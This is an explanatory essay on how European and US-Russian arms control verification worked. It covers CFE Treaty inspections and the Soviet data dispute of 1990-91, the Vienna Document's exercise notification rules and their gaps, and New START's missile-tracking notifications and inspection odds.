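Suppose Germany wants to check it. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, Germany gives at least 36 hours' notice that a team of up to nine inspectors will land at a named airport. The notice doesn't have to say which site they will visit. Between one and sixteen hours after landing, the inspectors name Borovka, and their escorts must normally get them there within nine hours. The regiment's commander may guess from the choice of airport that they might visit, but he has only those nine hours of certain warning, which is little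 time to hide dozens of tanks.

When the inspectors arrive, an officer tells them in a briefing that 70 tanks are in the barracks. Since the book lists 94, he has to say where the other 24 are. Because 24 is more than 15 per cent of the declared number, the team can choose that place for its next inspection. If the tanks have left for good, the Soviet Union should have reported the change within five days, and the Germans can check whether it did. If there were 110 tanks, the officer would have to explain where the extra ones came from, when they arrived and how long they were staying.

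The inspectors then count for themselves. They may carry cameras and tape measures and enter any building where equipment limited by the treaty is normally present, but only to confirm the number and model of the weapons. The hosts may shroud sensitive equipment and close off rooms whose only doors are two metres wide or less, since a tank could not get through. If they shroud something or close off a sensitive spot, they must say whether any weapons limited by the treaty are inside. These rules made it fairly easy to balance transparency against security, because an inspector can count a tank without learning how its armour or fire control works.

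### Fewer units, fewer inspections

The number of visits a state had to accept depended on how many "objects of verification" it declared. An object was, roughly, a regiment or separately based battalion that held equipment limited by the treaty, or a depot, airfield or training school where such equipment was kept. The quota was 20 per cent of a state's objects in the first 120 days, 10 per cent a year during the three years of reductions, 20 per cent in the 120 days just after the reductions, and 15 per cent a year from then on.

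The two alliances had argued over this formula. Koulik and Kokoski report that NATO wanted quotas based on a country's area and the number of weapons there, while the Pact wanted them based on the number of units, storage sites and training camps. By one independent estimate, NATO's formula would have led to about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. The final rule was closer to the Pact's proposal.

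The quota rule also rewarded a state for declaring fewer objects. A regiment with ninety tanks counted as one object, and so did a battalion with ten, so a government could lower its quota without giving up any weapons by collecting scattered vehicles into fewer units. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that battalions within 15 kilometres of each other or of their regiment's headquarters could also count as part of the regiment. It also notes that naval infantry were not objects, although their weapons counted towards the ceilings.

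In February 1991 the Soviet Union declared 910 objects. That meant 182 inspections in the first 120 days and 91 a year during the reductions. American officials had expected more than 1,900 objects, or about 190 inspections a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* (1990). NATO might not get all 91, because each of Moscow's five allies could use up to five a year from the same quota.

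A regiment had the same one-in-ten chance of a visit whether its country declared 910 objects or 1,900, so a smaller number of objects did not by itself weaken the checks on those that remained. The danger was that treaty-limited weapons might be somewhere that did not count as an object. Inspectors could look there only by requesting a challenge inspection, which covered up to 65 square kilometres of undeclared land. The host could refuse, but it then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that no limited equipment was present, according to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a Senate committee report that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Challenge inspections also counted against the same quota as visits to declared objects.

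### The missing Soviet weapons

The first exchange took place on 18 November 1990, the day before the treaty was signed. Delegates laid out their countries' data books on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace and walked around collecting everybody else's. The American negotiator Lynn Hansen said it had the "aura of a bazaar", according to the US inspection agency's history of the treaty. Within days, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons too low.

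Most of these weapons had gone east. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks west of the Urals, and in November 1990 it declared 20,694, a drop of 20,886. Soviet diplomats said that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000. A later *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), published by the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the country had moved 16,400 more tanks beyond the Urals since January 1989, along with 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces. Together, these explanations account for nearly all of the drop in tanks.

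The Soviet Union did not have to destroy weapons it had moved out of the treaty area before the signing. The Los Angeles Times reported that these transfers had roughly halved the number due for destruction, from 100,000 to 50,000. The British minister Douglas Hogg conceded in Parliament that the transfers were legal, but he objected to a large stockpile just outside the treaty's boundary (Hansard, 1991).

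Foreign Minister Shevardnadze had already listed the transfers in a letter to US Secretary of State James Baker on 13 October, five weeks before the exchange. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. So the Soviet declaration was mostly right on the largest question, and the first American estimates were wrong. This is good evidence that a data exchange can correct an exaggerated fear as well as expose a false claim.

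### Tanks for the navy

The Soviet book also showed that three army divisions had moved to naval command. It listed units by chain of command, so Western officers could easily find familiar divisions under an unfamiliar headquarters. Moscow argued that naval forces were outside the treaty, so the divisions' tanks did not count. It made similar claims for personnel carriers belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded its nuclear missiles, and for 18 light tanks in civil defence.

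The corrected figures of February 1991 put the disputed equipment at:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

Including the civil defence vehicles, the total was 5,457. This was less than a tenth of what the Soviet Union had moved beyond the Urals, but it did more damage to the treaty, because the ceilings meant very little if a state could exempt a tank by assigning it to the navy. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet reading.

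The third surprise was the low number of objects of verification. In October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told colleagues to expect 1,600 at signature, but the November book listed fewer than 1,000. States had to number their objects in sequence, so the last number on the list gave the total. Soviet diplomats said that many support units had lost all their treaty-limited equipment in the move east and no longer qualified as objects of verification. That may well have been true, since the transfers were real, but the transfers also reduced the number of inspections Moscow had to accept.

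### How the dispute ended

The treaty had created a Joint Consultative Group, with a member from every signatory, to deal with such questions. It also gave states ninety days to correct their first figures. The group met almost every month, and the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada raised their objections there, but the hard bargaining took place between Washington and Moscow.

In December the American negotiator James Woolsey flew to Moscow, where Defence Minister Yazov refused to count the naval equipment. In 1988 Yazov had told his allies that the Pact could no longer hide anything. Now he declared the weapons openly but denied that the limits applied to them. Woolsey told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body", according to the inspection agency's history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In their corrections of 14 February, the Soviets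 conceded some smaller items but kept the main exemptions. Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March he told the new Soviet foreign minister that 22 countries had signed and "only one has changed the rules".

In May, President Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. Moiseyev's proposals became the basis of a settlement that all 22 states accepted in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how it worked:

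- The naval units kept their 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, but the Soviet Union had to remove equal numbers elsewhere, in addition to its existing cuts.
- These units were open to challenge inspections but still did not count as objects of verification.
- The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 personnel carriers outside the ceilings, as internal security equipment.
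- From then on, all land-based equipment of the limited types would count, whichever service owned it, unless the documents specifically exempted it.

Neither government had to admit that it had misread the treaty. The drafting was also exact. The Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area, and American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators said it was absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

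The Soviet representative made a separate political promise in the consultative group about weapons beyond the Urals. The Soviet Union would destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces by the end of 1995, leaving enough visible evidence for others to confirm this by satellite. It would also not store the remaining weapons in sets that could quickly equip a division.

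The consultative group gave the smaller states a place to object and recorded the settlement, but it did not produce the compromise. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two big powers were settling everyone's business between themselves. The data exchange had identified every disputed weapon, yet Moscow held out for almost seven months. It probably gave way because it might otherwise have lost the treaty, which Washington would not ratify without a Soviet concession.

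### What the treaty achieved

Inspections began in July 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and its successors had divided its allowances. States had until November 1995 to finish their reductions. They could cut up, crush or blow up a tank, or convert some models into bulldozers or fire engines. Inspectors could watch this work as often as they liked, and these visits did not count against a quota.

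By the end of March 1995 NATO had made 90 per cent of its required reductions and the Eastern group 70 per cent, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. Germany finished in May, at a cost of more than 100 million Deutschmarks. Richer NATO members made some of their reductions by giving modern tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey. Under NATO's plan, the recipients were supposed to destroy older tanks in exchange.

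The treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Watson (2020) reports more than 5,000 on-site inspections. The treaty doesn't account for all of the disarmament, because many governments cut further than it required. In January 1999, NATO and its three newest members held 64,091 weapons limited by the treaty and were entitled to 89,026, according to the Arms Control Association. Defence ministries that were short of money and no longer expected a Soviet invasion would have scrapped many weapons anyway. The treaty made the cuts visible, which assured each government that its neighbours were making them too.

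States kept reporting changes through the exchange long after the big reductions. In *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings* (2017), the UK government noted that Ukraine had declared 205 more artillery pieces and 100 fewer tanks than the year before, and that Turkey's declared artillery had fallen from 3,208 to 2,807.

Russia fell behind on its promise to destroy weapons east of the Urals. Six weeks before the 1995 deadline, a Russian general told the consultative group that his country could not afford to finish, asked for three more years, and said the weather had already ruined the equipment. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, from the Federation of American Scientists, records that Russia received a new deadline of 2000 and agreed to leave hatches and engine covers open on weather-damaged vehicles and let foreign experts examine them. Progress had been faster inside the treaty area, where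 the cuts were legally required and inspectors could watch them, though money was short everywhere and the stockpile was enormous.

### The flank limits

New borders caused another problem. In 1990 the Soviet Union accepted a limit on the weapons it could keep in four military districts on its northern and southern edges. After the Soviet collapse, Russia kept two of them, around Leningrad and in the North Caucasus, and had to share the old allowance with Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Its active units there could have only 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces, about a tenth of all the weapons the treaty allowed Russia. The North Caucasus, once well inside the Soviet Union, was now Russia's southern border.

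In June 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a revision to the treaty that would exempt 400 tanks, 820 artillery pieces and 2,420 armoured combat vehicles, more than four times as many of those vehicles as his active units were allowed. Russia later said that the war in Chechnya prevented it from making the required cuts in the Caucasus. In 1996 the parties agreed to relax the limits, although Turkey, Norway and the Baltic states had worried about larger Russian forces near their borders, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* reported.

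Both sides knew how many tanks were in the Caucasus but disagreed about how many Russia should be allowed to keep there, so better data could not have settled this dispute. At a conference in June 2007, Russian officials were still asking for looser flank limits. According to the Hudson Institute, they complained that the treaty restricted Russia's deployments while American forces expanded in south-eastern Europe. Russia suspended its participation later that year and withdrew in 2023.

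## The Vienna Document: disclosure without limits on forces

The Vienna Document sets no limit on how many tanks a state may keep, so the quarrel over the flanks could not have happened under it. Diplomats finished the first version in November 1990, the month the CFE Treaty was signed. Unlike that treaty, the Vienna Document also included neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, and it now applies to all 57 OSCE states. It covers Europe as far east as the Urals and the Central Asian states.

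### What states report

By 15 December each year, every state gives the others a description of its forces, with the locations, manpower and major weapons of its units. Reserve units, which have few active soldiers in peacetime, were hard to include. The Soviet Union, Sweden and Switzerland all relied heavily on calling up reservists in wartime, and *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski, 2004) records complaints from such countries that the new rules would burden them with constant reporting. At first, foreign officers could check only active units. Since 1992 they have also been able to visit a reserve unit while it is temporarily active.

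States also tell each other about their defence plans and budgets, which cover what their armies intend to buy. Satellites and inspectors cannot check these intentions, so this part of the exchange depends more on trust than the lists of units do.

The document keeps the 42 days' notice for exercises agreed at Stockholm. A state must give notice of any exercise that reaches a threshold in the first column below, and must also invite observers if the exercise reaches one in the second. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) and Lachowski give the figures.

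| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a parachute assault or a landing by sea or helicopter | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The Vienna Document comes closest to capping forces where it limits how often a state may hold very large exercises. A state may hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops every three years, and must announce it two years ahead. It may hold six a year with more than 13,000 troops, of which only three may exceed 25,000. During the Cold War, NATO had opposed a Soviet proposal to ban the largest manoeuvres, because NATO's exercises were fewer but larger than the Warsaw Pact's. By the time states agreed on limits in 1992, they held few exercises large enough to be affected.

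### Visits and questions

Foreign officers can make two kinds of visit. In an inspection, up to four officers visit an area they have specified to check whether any military activity there should have been announced. The host has 24 hours to reply to the request, and the team may stay for 48 hours. In an evaluation visit, up to three officers visit a unit and compare it with its entry in the annual exchange.

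The Stockholm limit of three inspections a year remains, and a state need not accept more than one from the same country. The quota for evaluation visits is one for every 60 units that a state reports, up to a maximum of 15, and no single country may make more than a fifth of them. A state with 300 units would receive five visits a year, and a worried neighbour could make only one of them. A state would have to report 900 units to reach the maximum of 15 visits, while 900 objects of verification under the CFE Treaty's final quota of 15 per cent would have meant 135 inspections. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the two agreements count units differently.

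A state that sees another state's troops gathering and does not know why can ask for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can call a meeting with the other, which any interested state may attend. Either side can then bring the matter before all the OSCE states, which may recommend a solution but cannot impose one.

### An exercise of 14,000 troops

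Suppose Romania plans a land exercise with 14,000 troops, starting on 1 September. It would have to do the following.

| When | What Romania does | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 November of the year before | Lists the exercise in its calendar for the coming year | All 56 other states |
| By 21 July | Sends formal notice, with details of the forces down to brigades and regiments | All 56 other states |
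| Before the exercise | Invites observers, because 14,000 is above the 13,000 threshold | All 56 other states, which may send two observers each |
| During the exercise | Briefs the observers, lets them meet troops and commanders, and holds a final discussion with them | The observers who come |

In theory, 112 foreign observers could attend. The agreement also encourages Romania to let journalists watch. A neighbour that suspected the true number was 30,000 could also request an inspection, unless other countries had already used Romania's three for the year. Its inspectors would have to send a report to every OSCE state within 14 days.

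With 12,000 troops, Romania would still have to give notice but would not have to invite observers. With 8,900 troops and few enough heavy weapons, it would not have to give notice either.

### Ordinary use, 1990 to 2013

Lachowski counted the exercises large enough to require notice in each year from 1987, when the Stockholm rules took effect, to 2003. The table shows some of those years.

| Year | NATO | Warsaw Pact or former members | Neutral states | Total |
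|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 21 | 25 | 2 | 48 |
| 1989 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| 1990 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 1991 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1995 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2000 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2003 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From 1991 to 2003 there were 58 such exercises, only ten more than in 1987 alone, and former Warsaw Pact countries outside NATO held three of them. These totals understate the decline, because in 1992 states lowered the threshold for notice from 13,000 troops to 9,000, which added smaller exercises to the count.

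The Vienna Document did little to cause this fall, most of which came before the first version took effect, as the Cold War ended and governments cut their armies. Commanders also replaced many field exercises with computer simulations and trained smaller forces that could deploy quickly. Lachowski reads the low numbers as a sign of a safer Europe, but also notes that states were learning less about each other's training. Many of them reported each year that they had nothing to announce.

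Visits partly filled the gap. Under the 1992 edition, a state could request an inspection if it doubted that another was complying. The 1994 edition dropped the mention of doubt, and inspections became a routine way to look at a foreign army. By 2010 states were making around 150 inspections and evaluation visits a year, according to the OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*. That averages fewer than three per state, counting states such as Monaco and the Holy See that have little or nothing to inspect.

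The messages travelled over a dedicated computer network that the Netherlands set up in 1991. It linked 47 states by the end of 2003, when an upgrade cut the average delivery time to 30 seconds. Before the upgrade, a message could take half an hour to reach everyone. The network also carried CFE notifications, so officials in most European capitals used it every working day, in calm periods as well as tense ones.

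Lachowski judges that states generally complied, though with many partial failures. Turkey left its forces in northern Cyprus out of the first exchange but supplied the figures later in 1991. Some governments reported even when they were fighting or preparing to fight. In February 1999, during the Kosovo crisis, some gave notice of NATO's build-up in Albania and Macedonia and allowed observers to see it. That September, Russia for the first time gave notice of its operations against rebels in Chechnya, having given none during its earlier war there.

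States rarely used the procedure for unusual military activity. In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, von Arx (2012), who was then coordinating the negotiations on updating the document, counts two cases in the 1990s and three in the months before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. Georgia made one of those three requests and Russia made two. All the OSCE states met to discuss these three but found no solution. Most governments still thought the procedure had been useful as an early warning. It gave them a formal occasion to discuss the danger, but it could do little about a conflict that did not come from a misunderstanding.

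### How a large force can escape notice

The 42-day notice rule has an exception for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops, because notice would defeat the purpose of testing how quickly units can react. A state has to announce such an exercise only when the troops begin to move, which is when its neighbours most need to know whether they are watching a drill or the start of an attack. In *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a study for the Russian research group PIR Center, Shakirov (2019) accepts that Russia's unannounced readiness checks worry the West and suggests that Russia could be more open about them without any change to the rules.

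A government can also divide an exercise. If 24,000 soldiers train at the same time in three places, it can describe them as three exercises of 8,000, each below the threshold. Other states may suspect that a single headquarters is directing all three, but they would need to know the chain of command to prove it. Lachowski mentions a Russian exercise, partly in the Kaliningrad enclave between Poland and Lithuania, that allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts. When asked, Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the level that required notice. Switzerland asked Russia a similar question in February 2004 and received a similar answer. Neither case proves deception, since nobody outside Russia had a count to compare with Russia's. Later arguments over Russia's Zapad exercises were similar.

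Inspections could in principle have settled such cases, but a country can refuse any beyond its third in a calendar year, and states tend to use up this quota early. Lachowski found that visits bunched in the first three months of the year. Visits by friendly governments also count towards the quota. Large exercises often take place in late summer or autumn, when the quota may already be gone.

The Vienna Document's data exchange leaves out Russian units east of the Urals and American and Canadian units at home. Its rules on exercises mostly do not cover naval and air forces unless they support troops on land or put them ashore. Moscow had been asking for naval measures since 1977, and the United States was the main opponent. In the late 1990s Russia proposed that states announce naval exercises with 20 or more warships of at least 1,500 tonnes, but the others did not agree.

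Armies have also changed since 1992. Von Arx points out that a Soviet motor rifle division had 14,300 soldiers, so the 1986 threshold of 13,000 covered any exercise by a full division. By 2011 most armies organised their operations around brigades and task forces of 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, which could do a good deal of damage while staying well below the 9,000 threshold.

### Attempts to lower the thresholds

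Support for lower notification thresholds in the early 1990s came mainly from the neutral and eastern European states. NATO replied that lower thresholds would interfere with everyday training, and that the purpose of notice was to dispel fears of a serious attack. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed thresholds of 5,000 troops, 150 tanks, 250 armoured combat vehicles or 150 artillery pieces, which were low enough to cover a large brigade. The 1999 edition kept the existing thresholds.

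Every OSCE state has to agree to a change to the Vienna Document, so one refusal is enough to stop it. The states could not even agree on a rule allowing inspectors to carry digital cameras, which most of them had been using for years. The *Vienna Document 2011* ended the deadlock. Among other changes, commanders were to give visitors fuller briefings and inspectors were asked to take account of the host country's national holidays, but the thresholds stayed where they had been since 1992.

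By then 35 states were sponsoring a proposal to lower them, the most that had ever backed a draft decision in the OSCE's security forum. Von Arx supported the idea but noticed that Western states would have had to announce almost nothing new, presumably because they seldom trained with so many troops, while Russia would have had to report a good deal more. Russia's proposals likewise covered areas where NATO had more to disclose, namely multinational rapid reaction forces, large troop movements across other countries, and navies.

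In the spring of 2011, Russia said it no longer wanted a substantial update to the Vienna Document straight away, for three reasons. It did not want new obligations while it was reorganising its army. It had lost many of its arms control experts during a decade in which, it said, other states had refused to update the document or ratify a revised CFE Treaty. And the future of conventional arms control in Europe was uncertain. The first reason was plausible but temporary. Russia was partly responsible for the third, since it had suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, although some Western governments had responded by refusing to discuss Russian proposals on the Vienna Document.

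Many NATO members already backed lower thresholds in 2011, when Russia was already asking to wait. The Arms Control Association therefore oversimplifies when it says that Russia wanted to modernise the document before 2014 and NATO did not, and that the two sides swapped positions afterwards. Russia also continued to propose smaller changes. In 2012 it obtained a decision encouraging but not requiring states to announce a major exercise even if it fell below the thresholds.

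After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, its objection became more general. Shakirov says Moscow would discuss changes only as part of a wider settlement that included normal military relations with NATO and new talks on conventional forces. It saw little reason to help NATO learn more about the Russian army while NATO openly described Russia as a challenge. He says Russia might want in return information on the forces that NATO rotates through other countries, visits to naval bases, and inspections of American missile defence sites in Europe. These are real interests, and an agreement that included some of them would have been more balanced. But Russia also benefited from keeping the existing rules, which allowed it to hold large exercises at short notice.

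In 2019 Germany and 33 other states, including every NATO member, proposed a package of changes. Russia rejected it outright, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), which blames Moscow for the failure to make any of the scheduled updates since 2016. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) still recommends reviewing the rules on notice and observation, and draws attention to drones and long-range precision weapons. A small unit with fewer than 9,000 troops and 250 tanks can now use these weapons to hit targets far behind the front.

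## START and New START: tracking individual missiles, 1991 to 2022

Under the Vienna Document, states report on military units but not on anything smaller. From 2011, the United States and Russia reported on individual long-range nuclear weapons under the New START treaty. Each gave the other an identifying number for every missile and heavy bomber the treaty covered, and notified the other within days when one changed status. They based this system on the one in START I, an earlier treaty.

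### START I: a fixed number for each type of missile

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991. It came into force in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. START I's memorandum listed the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base, along with the dimensions and weight of each type, whereas the SALT II memorandum had given only totals. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271.

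Nobody had counted these warheads, because they sit under a missile's nose cone, where satellites can't see them. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and analysts can usually work out which type of missile is inside, so the negotiators gave each type a fixed number of warheads. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* takes the number for existing types from the memorandum. For a new type, the number was the most re-entry vehicles (the parts that bring warheads back down through the atmosphere) that the missile had carried in a flight test. A Soviet SS-18 missile counted as ten warheads and an American Trident II as eight, regardless of how many each missile actually carried. An inspector who looked under a nose cone only had to confirm that the missile carried no more than its assigned number.

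This attribution rule was easy to check but gave inaccurate totals, because after the Cold War the United States took warheads off many missiles and kept the missiles. The last START I exchange, in July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 deployed warheads to the United States, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. The exchanged figure was correct under the treaty's counting rule, even though it was almost three times the real number.

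START I already had some of the features that people associate with New START. The two sides renewed the whole database every six months, and the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the notification rules shows that they also had to report most changes within five days. Some missiles had identifying numbers too, although the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* applies only to missiles for mobile launchers. Unlike a missile in a silo, a missile on a truck can move, so a satellite may photograph the same one twice or miss it altogether. For the same reason, American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built its mobile missiles.

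### Telemetry

Under SALT II, the country testing a missile judged which of its telemetry signals the other side needed. START I largely removed that choice by requiring each side, with a few exceptions, to broadcast its test measurements unencrypted and then hand over recordings with the information needed to interpret them. The attribution rule made these signals important because they helped analysts work out how many re-entry vehicles a new missile released. They also helped establish how much weight the missile could carry, which START I limited as well.

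New START did not limit payload or the number of warheads on a type of missile, so the two sides no longer needed telemetry to check compliance. They still kept a small exchange, which a U.S. State Department fact sheet (2010) classes as a transparency measure. Each year the two governments would agree on how many launches to cover, up to five, and each would supply data on that number. Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the exchange should not undermine the potential of either side's weapons.

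The rules for handing over the recordings were still elaborate. A recipient had 180 days to complain that a recording was incomplete or of poor quality, and the sender had 60 days to answer. Each side had to demonstrate its playback equipment, and could ask to buy the other side's equipment and have its own staff trained to use it. A recipient could have made little use of the recordings without the equipment and the key to the measurements.

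American senators were not sure how useful the telemetry exchange was. They made their approval of New START conditional on a regular report. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) had to cover, among other things, how far either side encrypted its telemetry and whether the exchanges were useful.

### What New START changed

START I expired in December 2009, and for fourteen months neither country could inspect the other's long-range weapons. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. The text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* sets limits that each side had to meet within seven years:

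- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

A launcher here is a silo, a truck that carries and fires a missile, or a tube on a submarine. A missile counts as deployed when it is in or on a launcher, and an empty silo is a non-deployed launcher. The negotiators added the limit of 800 late in the talks so that neither side could keep hundreds of empty launchers ready to fill if the treaty collapsed. The treaty did not limit missiles in storage.

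The biggest change was in how the two sides counted warheads. A missile carrying three re-entry vehicles now counted as three warheads, even if it was designed for eight. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the new limit 74 per cent below START I's limit of 6,000 and about 30 per cent below the 2,200 allowed by a 2002 treaty. The second percentage is a much better measure of the change, because the first compares limits based on different counting rules. The American force of 2009 would have counted as close to 6,000 warheads under the old rule, but the actual number was close to 2,200.

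The treaty made an exception for bombers, counting each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry as many as twenty cruise missiles. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would normally have been zero. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, defends this rule on the grounds that bombers are slow and therefore poorly suited to a surprise first strike. Even so, the published warhead totals understated what the two air forces could deliver after a few days of preparation.

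| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted on a missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on it |
| Missiles and bombers with their own identifier | Missiles for mobile launchers | Every missile and heavy bomber |
| Full update of the database | Every six months | Every six months |
| Types of inspection | Nine | Two |
| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Telemetry | Nearly all test flights | Up to five launches a year, by agreement |

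The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes New START's verification system as cheaper and simpler than the old one. Critics in Washington thought it was also weaker, because inspections had fallen from 28 to 18 and the American inspectors had left Votkinsk permanently. Supporters replied that one New START visit to a base did the work of two START I visits, and that Russia had about half as many sites to inspect as the Soviet Union had declared in 1991. The supporters seem to be right about the inspections. Leaving Votkinsk was a loss, though, because inspectors at the gate had been able to see every missile leave, and advance notice of a missile's serial number is useful only if somebody later checks the number.

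### From the factory to the silo

Suppose that Russia builds an RS-24, a solid-fuelled missile with four warheads, at Votkinsk and installs it in an empty silo. Its officers would send these messages to Washington through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers:

| Event | Deadline | What the message contains | Change in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | Type, identifier, factory, date of exit | Russia has one more non-deployed missile |
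| It reaches a maintenance site at the missile base | Within 5 days | Identifier, place, date, new total at the site | The base has one more non-deployed missile |
| Crews load it into the silo | Within 5 days | Identifier, silo and its coordinates, date | The missile and the silo both become deployed |
| The six-month period ends | Within 30 days | Everything in the database, including warheads | The warhead total rises by four |

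The treaty starts to apply to the missile as it leaves the factory. The 48 hours' notice gives the United States time to arrange for a satellite to observe the missile. The journey to the base may take no more than 30 days, so Russia cannot keep a missile away from its base indefinitely by claiming it is in transit.

None of this affects the three limits until crews load the silo. Russia then has one more deployed missile counting towards its limit of 700. Its launcher total stays the same, because the silo already counted towards the 800 when it was empty. The four warheads take longest to appear in the data, because the five-day rule covers every change except those to warhead data, which can wait for the six-monthly update. A country could therefore add or remove warheads in March, and the other country's record of its total would be out of date until September.

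Every message follows a printed form, and the U.S. Department of Defense has published blank copies. Each message has a reference number in its heading. For example, RNC/SOA 15-0230/9 is the 230th Russian message of 2015, sent on form 9, which is for missiles leaving a factory. Another field gives the number of any earlier message about the same change, so a clerk can trace a missile back through the files. If an entry is unclear, the recipient can send a query, which the other side must answer.

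Russia files the same forms for the rest of the missile's life. If engineers take it out for maintenance, it and the silo become non-deployed again, and Russia has five days to report this. If the army fires it in a test, Russia gives the launch notice agreed in 1988, and the missile leaves the database after the flight. If Russia decides to scrap it, it must announce the plan 30 days ahead and report again when the work starts and finishes. The procedures for destroying weapons also made the results visible to satellites. A crew could eliminate a bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, or by cutting the fuselage in two, but then had to leave the pieces outdoors for 60 days.

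Identifiers make it much harder to hide a spare missile. Suppose a country declares 60 missiles of one type but secretly owns 65. If it reports only totals, it can show inspectors any missiles it likes, as long as no site holds more than it declared. Once each missile has its own number, an inspector can read the number and check whether that missile is on the list and should be at that base that day. The five extra missiles would need copied numbers, and the deception would fail if inspectors found the same number in two places. Russia could choose how to mark its missiles, and the United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers.

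The notifications left out details that would have endangered the weapons. Silos cannot move and satellites can see them, so a country gave away little by supplying their coordinates. Mobile launchers and submarines, however, survive an attack by being hard to find. Russia did not have to report where its mobile launchers were while they were on patrol, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that a missile an enemy cannot find makes a first strike less attractive. Once a bomber had been away from base for 24 hours, its country had to name the place if the bomber was inside that country, but only the region, such as "Northern Europe" or "East Asia", if it was abroad.

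### What an inspector sees

Of each country's 18 inspections a year, ten could be Type One visits, to bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight were Type Two visits, to places such as storage depots, test ranges and repair plants, where inspectors checked non-deployed weapons or confirmed the other side's reports that it had converted or destroyed weapons. Inspectors could also use Type Two visits to return to closed bases.

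Suppose an American team makes a Type One visit to the base with the new RS-24. It names the base only after landing in Russia. Russian officers tell the team how many warheads are on each deployed missile at the base, and the team then picks one missile to examine, in this case the RS-24. The missile is in a closed tube that hides the number on its body, so Russia has to display a copy of the number at or near the silo. The inspectors compare that copy with the database. Russian technicians then expose the front of the missile, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors count the covered objects.

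They should count four. If there is a fifth, the Russians may explain that it is a decoy or ballast, which the treaty does not count, and can use a radiation detector to support this. If doubts remain, the team can record them in the inspection report, and Washington can raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which the treaty set up for disputes. The inspection provides solid evidence about one missile. It also tests the information on the others, because the Russian officers had to state all the numbers before they knew which missile the Americans would choose.

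### The odds of finding a hidden warhead

Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose that a country has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them, and that inspectors examine ten different missiles, chosen at random. The first has a 360 in 400 chance of being honest. If it is, 359 of the remaining 399 are honest, and so on. The chance of finding at least one violation is:

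1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 351/391) ≈ 0.66

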